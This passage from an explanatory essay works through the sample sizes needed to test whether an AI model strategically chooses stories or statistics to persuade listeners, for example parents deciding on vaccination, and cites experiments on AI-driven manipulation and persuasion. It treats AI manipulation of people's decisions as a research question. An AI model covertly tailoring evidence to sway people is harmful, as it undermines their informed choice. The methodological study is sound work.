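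Even clear evidence that a model chooses strategically between stories and statistics would not prove manipulation. Researchers would still have to check whether the model warns listeners when a story is unusual.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose parents rate their willingness to vaccinate on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The researchers want 80 percent power, meaning that if a difference of a given size exists, they would detect it in 80 of 100 such experiments. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

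n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

For a difference of 1 point between stories and statistics, this is 16 × 400 ÷ 1, or 6,400 people per group and 12,800 in total. (The 16 is a rounded figure. The more exact multiplier, 15.7, gives about 6,300.)

Finding out whether the better style depends on the listener takes far more people. The researchers need four groups, with doubters and postponers each split between those who read a story and those who read statistics. The interaction is the lead of stories over statistics among postponers minus that lead among doubters, and its multiplier is 32. Detecting an interaction of 1 point requires 12,800 people in each group, or 51,200 altogether.

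An interaction of that size would help a persuader very little. Stories might lead statistics by half a point among postponers and trail by half a point among doubters. If the two kinds of parent are equally common, even a model that always chooses correctly would gain only 0.25 points over always using stories. To detect that gain by comparing the two approaches directly, researchers would need 102,400 people in each group, about ten times as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine of their experiments.

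Existing studies are much too small for this. Their groups had 1,020 to 1,218 people in each domain. On the scale in this example, 1,200 people per group could reliably reveal a difference as small as about 2.3 points, or an interaction as small as 3.3. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on financial and emotional decisions with 233 people. If split into two equal groups, a sample of that size could reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 7 points. Experiments like these can detect strong manipulation, but choosing between stories and statistics could easily have a benefit even if they found none.

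Researchers can greatly reduce these sample sizes. If people's ratings before the message correlate at 0.8 with their ratings afterwards, adjusting for the first rating cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 20 to 12 points. Detecting the 1-point interaction then requires about 4,600 people per group, or 18,400 in total. Asking each person about several issues, with a randomly chosen style for each, would reduce the sample further. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the benefit of personalisation to within about 0.2 points, so a precise test is possible with enough conversations.

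Researchers may do better to look for larger interactions. Detecting an interaction of 3 points takes a ninth as many people as detecting one of 1 point, or about 5,700 in total without any adjustment. Small pilot studies could identify groups of listeners who differ sharply, such as people who can't interpret a percentage and people who work with percentages every day. Researchers could then run the full experiment only on those groups.

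Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. This is partly because a computer can check a proof, but it takes thousands of people to tell whether one message persuades slightly better than another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects from experiments have not appeared outside them. That may be right about AI persuasion in general, but real-world observation can't replace experiments for detecting small effects. Even if every chatbot gained a quarter of a point by choosing better evidence, the gain would not be visible in an election result or a vaccination rate.
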